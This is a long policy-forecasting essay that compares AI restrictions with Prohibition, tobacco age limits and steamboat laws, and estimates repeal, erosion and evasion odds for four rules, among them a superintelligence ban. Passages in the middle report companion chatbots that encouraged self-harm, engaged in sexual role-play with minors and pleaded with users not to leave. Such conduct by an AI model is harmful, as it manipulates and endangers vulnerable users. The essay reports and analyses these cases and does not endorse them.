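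*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) compared Google searches in each state that passed an age-verification law with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states whose searches had followed the same path before the law. If the two diverged afterwards, the law was the likely cause. Three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than in the control. Searches for a large rival that did not check ages were 48% higher, and searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, were 24% higher.

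These percentages start from different totals, so they cannot be combined into a share of people who evaded the law. Google's figures also count searches rather than visits, and they do not separate minors from adults who dislike showing identification. Some minors may have given up. But the size of the shift to the rival site suggests that when only some suppliers obey a rule, it mostly benefits those that don't.

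A similar pattern appeared in Britain when it began to enforce age checks in July 2025. Visits to Pornhub fell by 47% in about two weeks, according to the analytics company Similarweb, while VPNs became the most downloaded free apps on Apple's British store. A British visitor who uses a VPN appears to be in another country, so the fall in visits overstates the fall in use.

New York's companion law applies to any user physically in the state, even if their connection appears to come from elsewhere. It is uncertain whether a company could be blamed for failing to recognise a teenager using a VPN, because the law requires only that the company's age check "reasonably guard against circumvention".

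Italy provides the closest test of a ban on a chatbot itself. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing the lack of age checks and of a legal basis for training on personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country and restored it four weeks later, after adding an age declaration, clearer information and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

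Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on the code-sharing site GitHub. In the first two working days of Italy's ban on ChatGPT, the Italians' output fell by around half compared with output elsewhere, then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time.

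The recovery probably came partly from people who regained access, but the study had no data on which programmers were using ChatGPT. Some may have gone back to working without it, which was easier in 2023, when it had been available for only four months. Programmers are also unusually good at getting around blocks. A ban on AI companions for teenagers would affect users who are less skilled but have more free time to look for workarounds.

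### The three-month lag of open-weight models

People can avoid age checks by running an open-weight model at home. New York's law applies to operators, meaning those who provide a chatbot to a user. When someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, there is no operator for the attorney general to sue. Companies that host such models for the public would count as operators, but they may be small, foreign or hard to find.

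A restriction on the leading companies matters most while their models have capabilities that open-weight models lack. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind closed models on 3 December 2026. He used scores on tests by the firm Artificial Analysis to find when closed models had reached the same level. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

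The lag is an average over many abilities, and it doesn't matter for some restricted uses. Writing erotica or posing as a girlfriend doesn't require the best model, and open-weight models could do both years ago. If only the newest systems can perform a task, a rule on American companies could withhold that ability for roughly three months from people willing to use a Chinese model.

Determined users can get around some restrictions by running open-weight models, but most people will not go to that trouble. The largest models need expensive hardware, and a teenager with a phone is more likely to use whatever app is popular at school. The apps' own rules and age checks still determine what most people see.

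## Does the comparison with alcohol hold for AI?

Only a few writers have compared restrictions on AI with Prohibition or the temperance movement, and most of them were not asking how long restrictions last. The best known is Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who opposes most AI regulation. In a June 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, he sorted supporters of AI restrictions into "Baptists", who sincerely believe that a restriction will do good, and "Bootleggers", who expect to profit from it. Economists borrowed these names from Prohibition. Confino (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’* that Andreessen thinks large AI companies want a "government-protected cartel" that start-ups and open-source developers cannot enter.

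Andreessen's use of the comparison doesn't imply that AI restrictions will fade. He thinks the "bootleggers" usually win, and a company that profits from a rule has a reason to defend it. The actual bootleggers also profited from Prohibition, but they could hardly campaign for it in public.

On the other side, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman compares big technology companies with the alcohol industry in *Tempering the power of the machine*, an extract from his 2025 BBC Reith Lectures. Stanford CASI's *Rutger Bregman on Fighting For Humanity In the Age of the Machine* quotes his warning that public anger could become a movement "as fierce and unstoppable as the temperance crusade". Bregman reminds the companies that temperance activists even won a constitutional amendment. His point is about how far an angry public can go, and it would hold regardless of how long the resulting law lasted.

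Elton (2026) also admires temperance but doubts that legislation would work, because he expects citizens to bypass it. He wants a "neo-Temperance" movement against phones and AI that relies on pledges and social disapproval. His model is Britain, where drinking peaked in 1876 and a Royal Commission declared in 1931 that drunkenness had "gone out of fashion". Britain never had national prohibition, but taxes, shorter pub hours and the First World War also reduced drinking.

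An opponent of age limits on chatbots, writing in DC Journal, compares them to the drinking age, which teenagers evade with fake IDs. But the writer accepts that studies have found benefits from a minimum age of 21. Every state has had that limit since the late 1980s, which suggests that a restriction can last even if many people break it.

### The case for expecting AI restrictions to fade

Other writers treat Prohibition as a warning about bans in general. Oxford University Press' *Prohibition* (2018) addresses the warning to anyone who wants to ban other social ills. Applied to AI, the full argument has four premises:

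1. Prohibition fell because it rested on moral conviction more than on evidence.
2. The AI restrictions in question rest on the same footing.
3. The conditions that brought Prohibition down are present for AI.
4. Nothing specific to AI offsets them.

Therefore these restrictions will fade.

The argument is more plausible if "fade" includes erosion and narrowing as well as repeal. Its defenders can also discount the large majorities that have voted for recent AI laws, because Prohibition's supporters had a large Senate majority only five years before repeal.

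### Did moral conviction bring Prohibition down?

Prohibitionists had real evidence that drinking did harm. Even Reason's *Repeal Day Lessons for Tobacco Prohibitionists*, which opposes tobacco bans, concludes that the problems the reformers identified were real. According to American Heritage, many progressive city-dwellers saw the liquor trade, like sweatshops and tenements, as a threat to public health.

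The voting record is a bigger problem for the first premise, because most of those who switched were disappointed moderates. If moral conviction had been the weak point, Prohibition should have lost the most support among committed drys.

Someone who accepts all this can still blame moral conviction for how the law was designed. The first premise then becomes that committed drys wrote a stricter law than their allies wanted, and that those allies withdrew their support as the law's drawbacks grew. This version fits the evidence much better. It also implies that someone forecasting AI policy should pay less attention to the strength of supporters' moral feelings and more to whether a rule goes further than most of its supporters want.

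### Do AI restrictions rest on conviction?

Only a minority of people oppose a use of AI outright. Most of them say that no benefit would change their minds, but lawmakers usually defend restrictions by pointing to harm. In *From Bans to Recalls*, the law professor Gaia Bernstein (2026) makes a detailed case against AI companions based on harm. Bernstein describes three kinds. First, companions lack safeguards, so some have encouraged self-harm or engaged in sexual role-play with minors. Second, their makers design them to create emotional dependence. Third, they may stop children from learning social skills, since a companion that always agrees gives no practice in handling conflict.

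Bernstein argues that the proposed "bans" on AI companions for children are product recalls. A recall takes an unsafe product off the market until its maker redesigns it and shows that it is safe. Someone who sincerely wants a recall does not have a moral conviction in the psychologists' sense, because they would let the product return if it proved harmless.

The evidence of harm is mixed, however. Bernstein cites research that found some advantages in moderate use but more loneliness and lower well-being with heavy, long-term use. This may be partly because lonely people use chatbots more. In another study she cites, 3% of participants reported that the companion app Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, tells lawmakers in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) not to "perpetuate the 'addiction' narrative".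 A restriction based on this mixed evidence could lose support if better studies found little harm.

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence disagree about whether evidence could ever end it. According to Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition*, the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban. He was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, wants a federal AI agency and might accept a pause of several years,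 but opposes a permanent ban. Marcus resembles the voters who wanted saloons closed but did not expect to lose beer as well.

People may object to AI out of moral conviction even when they give other reasons. Some who cite studies of dependence would presumably still object to a romantic AI companion for twelve-year-olds if a company showed it was safe. Convictions can also grow out of harm. *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023) predicts that people who lose jobs or suffer other harm from AI will come to see it as evil and stigmatise the people who build it.

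The second premise therefore fits objections to machine-made art or adult romance with chatbots better than it fits rules that protect children. Even where it is true, it doesn't help the argument much, because Prohibition's committed supporters stayed loyal, and moral conviction about AI could likewise make a restriction last longer.

### Are the conditions for collapse present?

Two of the conditions associated with Prohibition's fall, mass demand and cheap hidden supply, clearly exist for AI in general. Visible enforcement costs and lost revenue are so far much smaller than they were under Prohibition. Organised opposition to the restrictions is strong but divided.

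**Mass demand.** The Lexington Institute, a think tank, concludes from Prohibition that if large numbers of people want something badly enough, "they are going to get it regardless of whether it is legal". Surveys cited by Bernstein found that 64% of American teenagers use chatbots and 52% of Americans use them weekly. A third of teenagers had used them for personal interactions such as emotional support, friendship or intimate relationships. ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) cites a survey in which 72% of young people had tried an AI companion.

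Most restrictions don't affect most of this demand. Teenagers barred from using flirtatious companions can still ask a chatbot about algebra, and they are too young to vote. A ban on companions for adults would anger voters. A ban on superintelligence would take nothing away from current users, unless lawmakers defined the term so broadly that the ban covered products already on sale.

Hidden supply is easier and cheaper to maintain for AI than it was for alcohol, because a bootlegger had to keep buying sugar and paying drivers, while a downloaded model can answer questions for years without a new delivery. The law professor Michael Geist (2026) expects teenagers who lose access to ChatGPT or Claude to turn to open models on their own laptops, or to offshore services with no safety teams. CEPS (2026), a European think tank, reports that the best closed model led the best open one by only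 3.3% on one popular leaderboard, and argues that restraint by closed developers works only until open models catch up.

Many developers already use foreign open models. a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* says Chinese open models accounted for up to 30% of AI usage in some weeks of 2025. That figure comes from a study with OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, so it probably overstates Chinese models' share among ordinary users. a16z also invests in AI and wants the government to support American open models.

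Enforcing Prohibition burdened the public more visibly than enforcing AI restrictions does. By 1929 federal agents alone had arrested more than half a million people, according to American Heritage. AI restrictions mostly penalise companies and have not led to gang violence. The burden that ordinary people notice is the age check. Critics of the GUARD Act, a federal bill to keep minors off AI companions, object to its mandatory age verification, as in the Washington Examiner's *False GUARD* (2026). Age checks can also expose personal data. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users, which the contractor used to review disputes about age.

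A ban on superintelligence could need much harsher enforcement than Prohibition did. Marcus quotes a social media post saying that violators of the Sanders bill would face 20 years in prison.

**Lost revenue.** No American government depends on a chatbot tax the way Washington once depended on liquor taxes. But governments want the growth they expect from AI. Elton argues that the British government cannot seriously restrict YouTube while it relies on Google's parent company for help with energy research and public services. This concern applies more to a pause on advanced AI, which could stop large investments, than to a rule about what chatbots may say to children. Bregman's proposed tax on the advertising revenue of attention-seeking apps, which Elton describes, could create a closer parallel with liquor, because governments that collected the tax would gain a reason to keep the apps popular.

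**Organised opposition.** Prohibition ruined the brewers, who might otherwise have paid for the campaign against it. AI companies stay in business under today's restrictions and can afford lawyers and lobbyists. But they do not all want the same thing. OpenAI supported California's law on companion chatbots, while xAI sued to stop Minnesota's law on nudified images.

Supporters of restrictions have organisational problems too. Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement cannot easily follow policy demands that keep changing. The drys could unite behind one demand that any voter understood. Children's safety groups have a similarly simple message, but those worried about advanced AI have variously asked for audits, limits on computing power, a pause and a ban.

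### What is different about AI

The fourth premise is the weakest as worded, because several features of AI help restrictions last. Other features make those restrictions more fragile than Prohibition was.

A few companies run the chatbots that most people use, so a government can regulate them directly, which helps restrictions last somewhat longer. Governments also closed the legal breweries easily during Prohibition, but illegal producers replaced them. Replacing a leading AI model is much harder because training one is very expensive. However, copying an open-weight model costs almost nothing, and nobody can recall the copies. They weaken any restriction on something that older open-weight models can already do.

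A company can build a rule into its product, so a chatbot can refuse a request without police searching a house or anyone going to jail. Of all the differences from alcohol, this is the strongest reason to expect restrictions on AI to last, because in García-Jimeno's account voters turned against Prohibition after seeing the crime that enforcement produced. Refusals can still annoy people, especially when a system mistakes a harmless request for a forbidden one. A company can also remove a rule as easily as it added it, so building rules into products does less to protect restrictions that companies set for themselves.

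Alcohol was the same substance in 1933 as in 1919, but AI can change enough within months to make a rule outdated. California's Senate Bill 1047, for example, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training and cost over $100 million, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 article in the *Washington University Law Review*. Analysts projected that this much computing would cost about $155 million in 2024 and $31 million by 2029. If the price fell at a steady rate, it would drop about 28% a year and fall below $100 million after roughly 16 months. After that, the law would not have covered a model trained with that much computing. The bill would have let a state agency change the computing threshold from 2027 but not lower the cost threshold.

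Technical change can also make a rule too broad. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and the company's president said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence. Thresholds and definitions that depend on ability therefore make a rule less durable. Rules about conduct, such as a ban on telling a child that a chatbot is human, should last longer.

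People also learn about AI's harms differently from alcohol's. Voters could compare drunkenness with crime under Prohibition because both were common. The deaths of teenagers after conversations with chatbots are much rarer, but news reports and lawsuits have made individual victims widely known. The harm feared from superintelligence has never happened. Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Andreessen objects that people who predict such a catastrophe cannot say what would prove them wrong.

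The public would learn little about the risk of a rare catastrophe from a few years without one. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that advanced AI carries a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe or a 0.01% chance. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 90.4% in the first case and 99.9% in the second. By Bayes' rule, after ten such years the person should lower their belief in the higher risk only from 50% to 47.5%. Many people would probably relax more than that. If a ban was in force during those years, they would notice its drawbacks but could not see whether it had prevented anything. This makes a ban less durable, although a serious accident could quickly make it more so.

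Courts could not strike down Prohibition because it was a constitutional amendment, but AI restrictions are mostly ordinary laws, and judges may treat what a chatbot writes as protected speech. Techdirt's *Don't Ban Kids From Using Chatbots* predicts that courts would strike down bans on chatbots for minors because narrower measures, such as parental controls, are available. Andreessen considers a ban on publishing open-source AI an attack on free speech. Free-speech law weakens legal restrictions on AI, but it could protect companies' own rules, because a company can argue that the government may not force it to produce erotica. An ordinary law is also easier to narrow than a constitutional amendment, so legislators can satisfy critics without fully repealing it.

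AI has far more productive uses than alcohol had. Prohibition made exceptions for alcohol's productive uses, such as medicine, and people used them to evade the law. FEE, a libertarian foundation, quotes a prescription for three ounces of whiskey every hour "until stimulated". A broad ban on AI would take away tutoring, translation and help with work, so more people would oppose it than would oppose a ban on entertainment. When Newsom vetoed limits on children's use of chatbots in 2025, he said that adolescents had to learn how to use AI safely.

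AI's productive uses weaken broad restrictions but may strengthen narrow ones, because companies can still offer a useful chatbot without the forbidden feature. A chatbot that won't flirt can do almost everything else, whereas near beer was a poor substitute for drinkers who wanted alcohol.

Dependence on a chatbot does not cause the physical withdrawal that heavy drinkers suffer. It can involve attachment to one character, and some companions produce pleas such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" when a user tries to go. A drinker who lost a favourite saloon could get much the same effect from a bootlegger's whiskey, but someone who loses a companion may find that no replacement feels like the same partner, as many Replika users did in 2023. Restrictions are therefore likely to meet the most resistance when they take away companions people already have. Restrictions that prevent attachments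 from forming should last longer, which is one advantage of starting with children.

### Steamboat boilers and other rival comparisons

American steamboat laws followed a very different course from Prohibition. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, captains competed for passengers by racing, and boilers often exploded. In April 1838, all four boilers of the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress passed a law that year requiring inspections, but it set no safety standard for inspectors to apply. It also required "suitable" lifeboats without specifying how many.

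In July 1852 the *Henry Clay* was lost near New York after a race. It carried about 500 passengers and only two lifeboats, and at least seventy people died. Thirty-three days later, Congress passed a stricter law that specified boiler materials, required a pressure test and made pilots and engineers obtain licences. Local officials still inspected the boats, and some were lax or corrupt. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, which was badly overloaded and had a poorly repaired boiler, exploded near Memphis and killed more than 1,700 people. In 1871 Congress created a national inspection service with uniform standards, and the Coast Guard still performs its duties.

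Congress strengthened a weak restriction on steamboats over 33 years, although operators had repeatedly evaded it. Unlike Prohibition, it was probably not repealed mainly because it targeted dangerous boilers, which passengers did not want, and still let them travel, whereas Prohibition banned the alcohol that drinkers were paying for. Steamboat accidents also had an obvious cause, and a steamboat was harder to hide than a still.

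These differences suggest that the right comparison depends on whether users want what a rule forbids. Rules that make chatbots respond properly to suicidal users resemble the boiler laws, since hardly any customer wants a chatbot that encourages suicide. Independent audits also resemble the boiler laws. A ban on sexual conversation for adults is closer to Prohibition, because the users want those conversations. Limits on flattery and simulated friendship for minors fall between the two. Children may enjoy these features while their parents, who can vote, see them as defects.

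Safety laws don't always last, though, because a rule that addresses a real danger can become intolerable once the technology improves. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of a self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag. Parliament exempted light vehicles from the old restrictions in 1896, as cars were starting to appear.

Writers can find a precedent for almost any forecast. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* likens critics of low-quality AI content to earlier moralists who attacked novels, comic books and video games. The Atlantic Council points to strong encryption in the 1990s and Bitcoin around 2021, which the US government considered prohibiting but never banned outright. Thierry (2026) lists restrictions that held, including bans on human reproductive cloning and blinding laser weapons. The American ban on supersonic flight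 over land has lasted 53 years and is only now being eased, for quieter jets. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* warns that people easily overlook such cases and become too pessimistic about restraint. Choosing only famous successes would make them too optimistic.

A ban on superintelligence doesn't closely resemble either alcohol Prohibition or steamboat regulation. Congress learned to regulate steamboat boilers because the country survived each explosion and could try again, while supporters of a superintelligence ban fear that humanity might not survive the first disaster. Human cloning is a closer comparison in one respect, because governments banned it before anyone had become used to having it. But few people wanted cloned children, and no industry stood to profit greatly from them. A national ban on superintelligence would also have to withstand competition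 from abroad. ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban, concedes in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that stopping American companies would not be enough, because Chinese companies such as Alibaba are also pursuing superintelligence.

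## Forecasts for four AI restrictions

Prohibition, the boiler laws and the bans on human cloning suggest very different futures for restrictions on AI. To estimate a probability from them, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases used for the starting estimate. That choice can affect the forecast more than all the later adjustments.

### Two starting rates

Suppose an AI restriction resembles the state cigarette bans, which lasted a median of ten years. If the repeal hazard h is constant, then

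h = 0.693 / 10 = 0.069, or 6.9% a year

chance of repeal within five years = 1 − exp(−0.069 × 5) = 0.29, or 29%

Now suppose it resembles the policies that narrowly won state referendums, of which about 80% were in place a century later. Then

h = −ln(0.80) / 100 = 0.0022, or 0.2% a year

chance of repeal within five years = 1 − exp(−0.0022 × 5) = 0.011, or 1%

The cigarette figure is about 26 times the referendum figure, and the whole difference comes from the choice of past cases.

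The 1% figure is too low for a new law because it spreads the losses evenly over a century, and repeals tend to come early. If all the losses had come in the first twenty years, the annual hazard in those years would have been 1.1%, and the chance of repeal within five years about 5%.

The formula also overestimates how long the cigarette bans lasted. Leaving out Illinois, where a court ended the ban, states repealed six of the fifteen bans (40%) within five years. But cigarettes are close to a worst case, because smoking spread so quickly. For most restrictions, the starting estimate should lie between these extremes.

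### Why public concern is weak evidence

Americans are worried about AI. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. In that survey, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans), and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

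These numbers help explain why legislators are passing restrictions, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the restrictions will last. A poll result can help predict durability only if it is more common before lasting laws than before short-lived ones, and strong public concern often comes before both. On the eve of America's entry into the First World War, eight states banned cigarette sales to adults and nearly two dozen others had bills pending, according to *Antismoking Movement Before 1950*. By the end of the war, the antismoking movement had begun to collapse.

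Most of the questions also measure worry, not views on drawbacks that respondents would face themselves. Quinnipiac did mention slower development, but few people would notice if a new model came out six months late. Far more would notice having to show identification to use a chatbot they already relied on.

People also want things that may conflict. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults call it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Most say the same about growing the economy, and about half say it about promoting innovation. Economic arguments could be made for or against restrictions, however. One truck driver told the reporters he feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, so a recession that voters blamed on AI could strengthen restrictions, just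 as the Depression helped the campaign against child labour.

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who worry about this has risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, at 44%. Changes of party control are among the best predictors of when Congress repeals laws, so a restriction that becomes one party's cause is at more risk of repeal when the other party wins.

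AI also decided few votes in November 2026, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the journalist Hashim (2026) excepts only certain local races and ballot measures. Many of those measures restricted data centres, and Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* notes that opposition to data centres is also about electricity bills and noise. If few people vote on AI itself, legislators can narrow a restriction with little risk to their seats.

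### Ranges over five years

The ranges below are rough judgements, and reasonable people could shift many of them by ten percentage points. They cover the period to December 2031 for the three existing rules, and the first five years after enactment for the superintelligence ban.

Here "erosion" also covers replacement by a narrower rule, and a restriction cannot count as both repealed and eroded. Evasion can occur with or without repeal or erosion. Evasion is "widespread" if at least a quarter of the rule's intended targets who want the restricted thing get it in a typical month. For superintelligence, evasion counts as widespread if even one evader succeeds.

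| Restriction | Repeal | Erosion | Widespread evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's ban on companion features for minors | 2–6% | 30–55% | 55–80% |
| OpenAI's rule against erotica for adults | 30–55% | 15–30% | Over 95% |
| New York City's school ban on generative AI | 25–45% | 30–45% | 65–85% |
| Federal ban on superintelligence, if enacted | 10–25% | 35–60% | 25–50% |

### Companion features for minors

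Age limits on tobacco are the best reference class for New York's law, because they also keep a product from minors while leaving it on sale to adults. Six states dropped their limits for a time. Over about fifty states and half a century, that is a repeal rate of roughly 0.25% per state per year, or a 1.2% chance of repeal within five years. This is close to the referendum figure, which is based on different laws.

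The estimate in the table is somewhat higher because New York's law is new and covers general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Parents may turn against the law if companies respond by withdrawing homework help. The teenagers who lose the features are unlikely to get it repealed, because they cannot vote until they are 18, when the law stops applying to them.

Erosion is much more likely, and tobacco is a poor guide to the legal part of that risk. In *Austin v. Tennessee* (1900), the Supreme Court upheld the states' power to ban cigarettes. A chatbot company can argue that its product's replies are speech, an argument tobacco sellers could not make about cigarettes. Congress could also override state laws. Hashim expects a federal AI law in early 2027 with a narrower override than the one in an earlier bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would leave states more room to regulate. Even without action by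 courts or Congress, a limit can weaken while it remains law, as some tobacco age limits did.

Evasion could become widespread even if most teenagers never tried to deceive anyone. OpenAI's system reportedly mistook 12% of minors for adults, which is already almost half of the one-quarter threshold. Teenagers who lie, borrow a parent's account or use a foreign service would add to that. Better age checks are the main reason the estimate isn't higher.

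A federal appeals court ruling could change the forecast most. The estimate for erosion should fall to 15–25% if the court upheld the law against a free-speech challenge, and rise above 80% if it blocked the main provisions. Erosion would also become more likely, whatever the courts decided, if the attorney general had no staff for these cases by 2028. The evasion estimate would fall by more than half if surveys showed that fewer than one in ten teenagers who want the features still get them.

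A fall in self-harm among teenagers would be harder to interpret. Supporters would credit the law, while opponents could say the danger had passed. Good evidence that the banned features had never caused much harm would threaten the law more, because many supporters defend it as a safety measure.

### Company rules against erotica for adults

The forecast here is for OpenAI, whose rule has the best-documented history. Repeal would mean that ChatGPT offers erotica to verified adults.

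Hollywood's Production Code, the closest long-lived precedent, was in effective force for 34 years. One ending in 34 years suggests about a 3% chance of ending each year, or 14% over five years. That is too low for OpenAI, because the studios enforced the code on one another, whereas OpenAI can change its rule alone, and its chief executive has already announced the change once. The seven weeks that Replika's full restriction lasted would also be a misleading guide, because Replika took away something its customers were using.

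A yearly chance of 7–15% seems reasonable, which gives a five-year chance of 30% (1 − 0.93⁵) to 56% (1 − 0.85⁵). Erosion would take a quieter form, such as allowing more explicit romance in fiction while still refusing pornography.

Public distrust protects the rule for now. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so OpenAI could expect little sympathy if its erotica reached a child. Congress may add a legal reason for caution. *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, describes Representative Lori Trahan's plans for a bill clarifying that companies can be liable when their AI systems act harmfully. If the bill passed, the repeal estimate should fall to perhaps 20–40%.

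The estimate would rise above 60% if independent testers found that an age check misclassified fewer than 1% of minors, or if paying customers were visibly leaving for services that allow erotica. Evasion is almost certain because adults can already use those services and a company's rule cannot stop them. The company may not regard their departure as a failure, and it threatens the rule only if it costs the company money.

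### School bans

New York City's previous ban on ChatGPT in schools lasted about four months. One case is too little evidence to conclude that such bans have a four-month half-life, which would mean that almost none survive five years. The rate for the cigarette bans is a better starting point because the school rules also restrict a product that is spreading quickly, and the authorities have limited means of enforcing them.

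There are reasons to adjust that 29% both up and down. The head of a school district can end a ban without asking voters or legislators, and it may become hard to buy new software without generative AI. But the present ban covers only elementary and middle schools, so the district can keep it while letting older students learn to use AI. Los Angeles' moratorium also covers teenagers, and a moratorium is by definition temporary, so the chance that Los Angeles ends it by December 2031 is more like 55–75%.

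The ban would probably weaken first through exceptions. A district might approve one tutoring program, then allow AI for pupils with disabilities or for lessons about AI. Each exception could be sensible, but together they could leave the ban with little effect. Pupils would evade the ban mostly by using AI for schoolwork on a phone or home computer, which should be more common in middle school than among six-year-olds.

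The most useful evidence would be a comparison of learning in schools with and without a ban. The estimated chance of repeal in New York should rise to 50–70% if pupils under the ban learned no more than similar pupils elsewhere, and fall to 10–20% if they clearly learned more. Changes in school spending would also be informative. Paying for supervised handwritten work would make the ban more effective, whereas a large contract for AI tutoring would suggest that officials were preparing to abandon it.

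### A ban on superintelligence

Congress would first have to pass a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill proposes prison terms for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which normally means forced dissolution. A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had built. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported endorsements from several AI company employees but gave the bill "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress.

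The odds improved slightly in November. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Democrats to put a ban at the top of their agenda. Other Democrats described milder plans to Reuters: protection from rising electricity costs, independent testing of advanced models, and clearer liability. Representative Zoe Lofgren, who wants to chair the House Science Committee, spoke of regulating AI while "fostering innovation". Hashim forecasts that a strong law will pass in the first few months of 2027, but that it will require testing and approval of the most powerful models rather than ban superintelligence outright.

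Any bill also needs President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Hashim wrote that Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. An override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat supported a ban, which is unlikely, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill that Congress must pass every year, as the policy analyst Ed Mills suggested to Reuters, but a modest testing rule would be much easier to attach than a ban.

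Public opinion does not clearly favour a ban either. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of AI development, 47% chose to slow down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated. Even that 30% endorsed a conditional halt, not the permanent prohibition in the Sanders bill. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

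Legislators can accept that something is dangerous and still choose a weaker remedy than a ban. In 1892 a Senate committee agreed with the WCTU that cigarettes were a public health hazard but told the petitioners to ask the states for help, and Congress never banned cigarettes.

The chance of a federal ban before the next president takes office in January 2029 is perhaps 1–3%, nearly all of it in cases where a serious accident changes Republican minds. Suppose there is an even chance that the new president would sign a ban and, if so, a 6–18% chance that Congress would pass one by the end of 2031. That adds 3–9%, for a total of about 4–12%. A law that requires approval for powerful models doesn't count as a ban, even if regulators approve nothing at first, because they could start approving models without a vote in Congress.

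If Congress enacted a ban, landmark federal laws would be the best reference class for how long it would last. Congress rarely repeals such laws in full, so 5% is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance of repeal within five years. In LegBranch, Ragusa estimates that divided government lowers the hazard of losing at least one provision by 25%, and that the enacting party's control of at least one chamber lowers it by 20%. If the two effects multiply, together they lower the hazard by 40% (0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60). A ban that passed with both parties' votes might be similarly protected.

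Other features of a superintelligence ban make its repeal more likely than that of most landmark laws. Companies would have large investments at stake, and years without a catastrophe might persuade voters that the danger had been exaggerated. Congress could also drop the ban to keep up with a foreign rival, without deciding that superintelligence was safe. Trump already objects to slowing down because China might gain an advantage.

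If this restriction fails, it will most likely be through gradual weakening. A definition that refers to human-level performance would soon require exceptions for systems already in use, and the armed forces would probably ask for exceptions too. Regulators could also keep the word "superintelligence" in the law but raise the level of ability that qualifies.

The estimate for evasion is lower than for the other restrictions because a large training project needs chips and electricity that are hard to hide. But evasion could do much more harm here, because a single developer who builds superintelligence in secret or abroad could defeat the purpose of a ban. A companion law would still give some protection to three-quarters of teenagers if the other quarter got around it. Sanders has compared the necessary cooperation with China to the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. An agreement that let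 each country inspect the other's largest data centres might halve the evasion estimate, but a declaration without inspections should hardly change it.

At the midpoints of these ranges, there is about a 3% chance (0.08 × 0.35) that Congress enacts a ban by the end of 2031 and that the ban then avoids repeal and erosion for five years. A deadly accident that investigators traced to an AI system acting on its own could raise the chance of enactment to 25–40%. Ten Republican co-sponsors in the Senate might double it. The testing law that Hashim expects would probably lower it, at least for a few years, by giving worried moderates something less drastic to support.
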